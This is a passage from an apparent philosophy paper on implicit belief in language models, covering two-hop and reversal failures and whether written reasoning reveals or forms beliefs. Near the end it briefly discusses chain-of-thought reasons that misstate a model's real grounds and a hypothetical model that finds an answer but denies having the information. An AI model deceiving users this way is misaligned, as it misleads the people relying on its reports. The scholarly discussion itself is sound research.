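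| Four-hop answer: who is the mayor of the city where Russ's spouse's teacher was born? | Yes | No | No | Rarely without writing | Rarely without writing |
| Do wild zebras wear overcoats? | Yes, if the model believes that wild animals wear no clothes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Closure's verdict is nearly the same in every case, so it can't help predict which questions the model will get right. The view that only records count treats the two-hop questions alike, although the model answers one immediately but has to write out a step for the other. The remaining columns match the model's behaviour more closely, but they differ on reversal. Agreement and conduct also depend on details, such as whether the question mentions Barrington, that seem to have little to do with what anyone believes about her.

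### Easy for whom

The easy-derivation answer has to measure how easy an inference is for the system whose beliefs are in question, not how short the proof is. In logic, reversing a statement of identity takes one step, from a = b to b = a, and joining the facts about Russ and Hay takes one substitution. If proof length measured ease, the model would implicitly believe both conclusions and would find reversal at least as easy as the two-hop question. In practice, a short written step usually solves the two-hop question but not the reversal. Cherniak allowed for such differences when he suggested that creatures with a different psychology might find different inferences easy.

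Harman requires that a person's explicit beliefs obviously imply the conclusion and that the person can easily reach it. People usually meet both conditions or neither, which may be why the difference has received little attention. GPT-4 can meet the first without the second. It readily inferred "B is A" when its prompt contained "A is B", so the implication was obvious to it. But when the premise was stored only in its weights, it could not reach the conclusion, because the reverse question did not lead it to the premise. Reaching a conclusion easily therefore has to include finding the premises easily, as it does for Smith and his match.

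Measuring ease separately for each system risks making the idea of derivation redundant. If the only evidence that a conclusion is easy for a model is that the model gives it when asked, then "it believes what it can easily derive" just means "it believes what it would answer".

Two kinds of evidence can distinguish between answers to this question. The first is how a model reaches a conclusion. A model that directly links "Imagine" to Yoko Ono would agree that the spouse of the song's singer is Yoko Ono without deriving it. Researchers can test for such a shortcut by editing a stored fact. If a model says that Russ's spouse was born in Showing because it combined who Russ's spouse is with where that person was born, then changing the stored spouse to someone from another city should change its answer.

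The other kind of evidence lets researchers use the training data to predict which questions will be easy for a model before they ask them. In the experiments on small networks, a model could use a fact as the second step of a two-hop question if the fact had also served as a second step in training. The order of the names in the training text predicts which reverse questions will fail.

The easy-derivation answer still has content when ease is relative to a system, but it is much harder to apply. We can often guess what a person implicitly believes by asking what obviously follows from what they have told us. That method gives wrong results for a language model, so we need experiments on similar models. Ease also comes in degrees, with no natural cut-off. Llama 3 needs one short sentence to find where Russ's spouse was born, while Gemini had to go through more than fifteen celebrities to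 identify the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. This is no objection if implicit belief also comes in degrees, as in *Change in view*, but then there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether the model believes the conclusion.

### Does writing the steps reveal a belief or form one?

When Llama 3 writes "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing", it could be expressing a belief it already had or forming a new one. On Audi's view it forms a new one, because until then it was only disposed to believe the conclusion. The likelihood tests by Balesni and colleagues support this, because they showed no sign that the model already believed the conclusion before writing it.

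Frankish (1998) describes something similar in people. He argues that they form some beliefs passively and others actively, and that forming the active ones typically involves using language. On his view, an active belief is a policy of using a claim as a premise. (He calls these virtual beliefs, but they are different from Crimmins's.) A model that writes that Russ is married to Hay, and then relies on that sentence, is doing something much like adopting a premise.

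Audi's distinction is harder to apply when the step is small. If you ask a friend where his cousin's wife was born, he might pause, think "that's Maria", and say "Lisbon". Most people would say that he already knew. If silently recalling her name doesn't make his belief new, it isn't clear why writing out a name should make a model's belief new. Writing out their thinking also helps models recall single facts that need no reasoning, and in those cases it seems more natural to say that the writing brings out something the model had stored.

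The opposing view is that written steps are part of the believer's own thinking. Harman observes that in most conversations people think out loud rather than plan their remarks, and he suspects that the language they speak becomes part of how they represent things. A single forward pass is an odd limit on what counts as a model's own thinking, since even a name of several tokens takes several passes to produce. Telling a model that normally reasons in writing to answer directly may be like demanding the friend's answer before he has thought of Maria.

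The difficulty with this view is deciding which derivable facts to exclude. A person with pencil and paper can work out that 347 × 29 = 10,063, but nobody would say they believed it before they started. Given enough room to write, a model can work out many facts, and if it already believed all of them, the view would attribute almost as many beliefs as closure does. Gemini's search for the free-diver looks more like the multiplication than like the friend's pause, because Gemini had to propose and reject many candidates.

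What a model writes may also be a poor guide to what happens inside it. Chalmers cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which chains of thought often gave false reasons for a model's answer, and he adds that they probably leave out many of its attitudes. Fierro and colleagues use the chain of thought to justify a belief. In the platypus example, the model had already answered that platypuses are mammals without writing out any steps, and they count it as knowing this because it can explain the answer in correct steps. The model had no earlier answer about Russ's spouse to justify, so the same method can't show that it believed the conclusion beforehand.

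The best evidence on whether writing revealed a belief or formed one is how well the model answers without writing. It did no better than chance on the invented couples, which suggests that writing formed a new belief. When the model can sometimes answer a real two-hop question directly, writing out the intermediate step may only make an available answer more reliable. Someone who counts writing as part of the model's thinking could accept these findings and still say that the researchers stopped the model before it had finished thinking. The dispute is then about whether the belief belongs to the network in a single pass or to the network together with the text it writes.

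### Ignorant, inconsistent or slow

If the model believes everything that follows from its beliefs, it believes that Russ's spouse was born in Showing and is just slow to say so. If only stored facts and easily derived conclusions count as beliefs, the model does not know where Russ's spouse was born when it cannot write out its reasoning. This differs from ordinary ignorance because the model can learn the answer without new information.

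A model that fails to combine two facts it believes is inconsistent only if it also believes something that conflicts with them. When Balesni and colleagues' models had to answer directly, they often named the wrong city. A wrong answer makes the model's beliefs inconsistent if it expresses a belief, but not if it is a guess, and a model that gives different cities for different wordings is better described as not knowing. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers as something like Schwitzgebel's in-between believing, and a stably wrong answer as a false belief. Even a real inconsistency need not be a serious fault. Harman thinks that people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs may sometimes have to live with it, because they lack the time or ability to find the best way to resolve it.

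The choice also affects whether a model counts as honest. In 2023 GPT-4 said that it had no information about who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. This was a false report about its own beliefs if it believed everything that followed from knowing who Tom Cruise's mother was, but an accurate one if it believed only what it could reach from the question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a model's behaviour counts as deception depends on what the model believes, and that its beliefs depend on context much more than those of people or animals. A model that found the answer by thinking and then denied having any information would be deceiving the user, even if its reply used the same words as GPT-4's.
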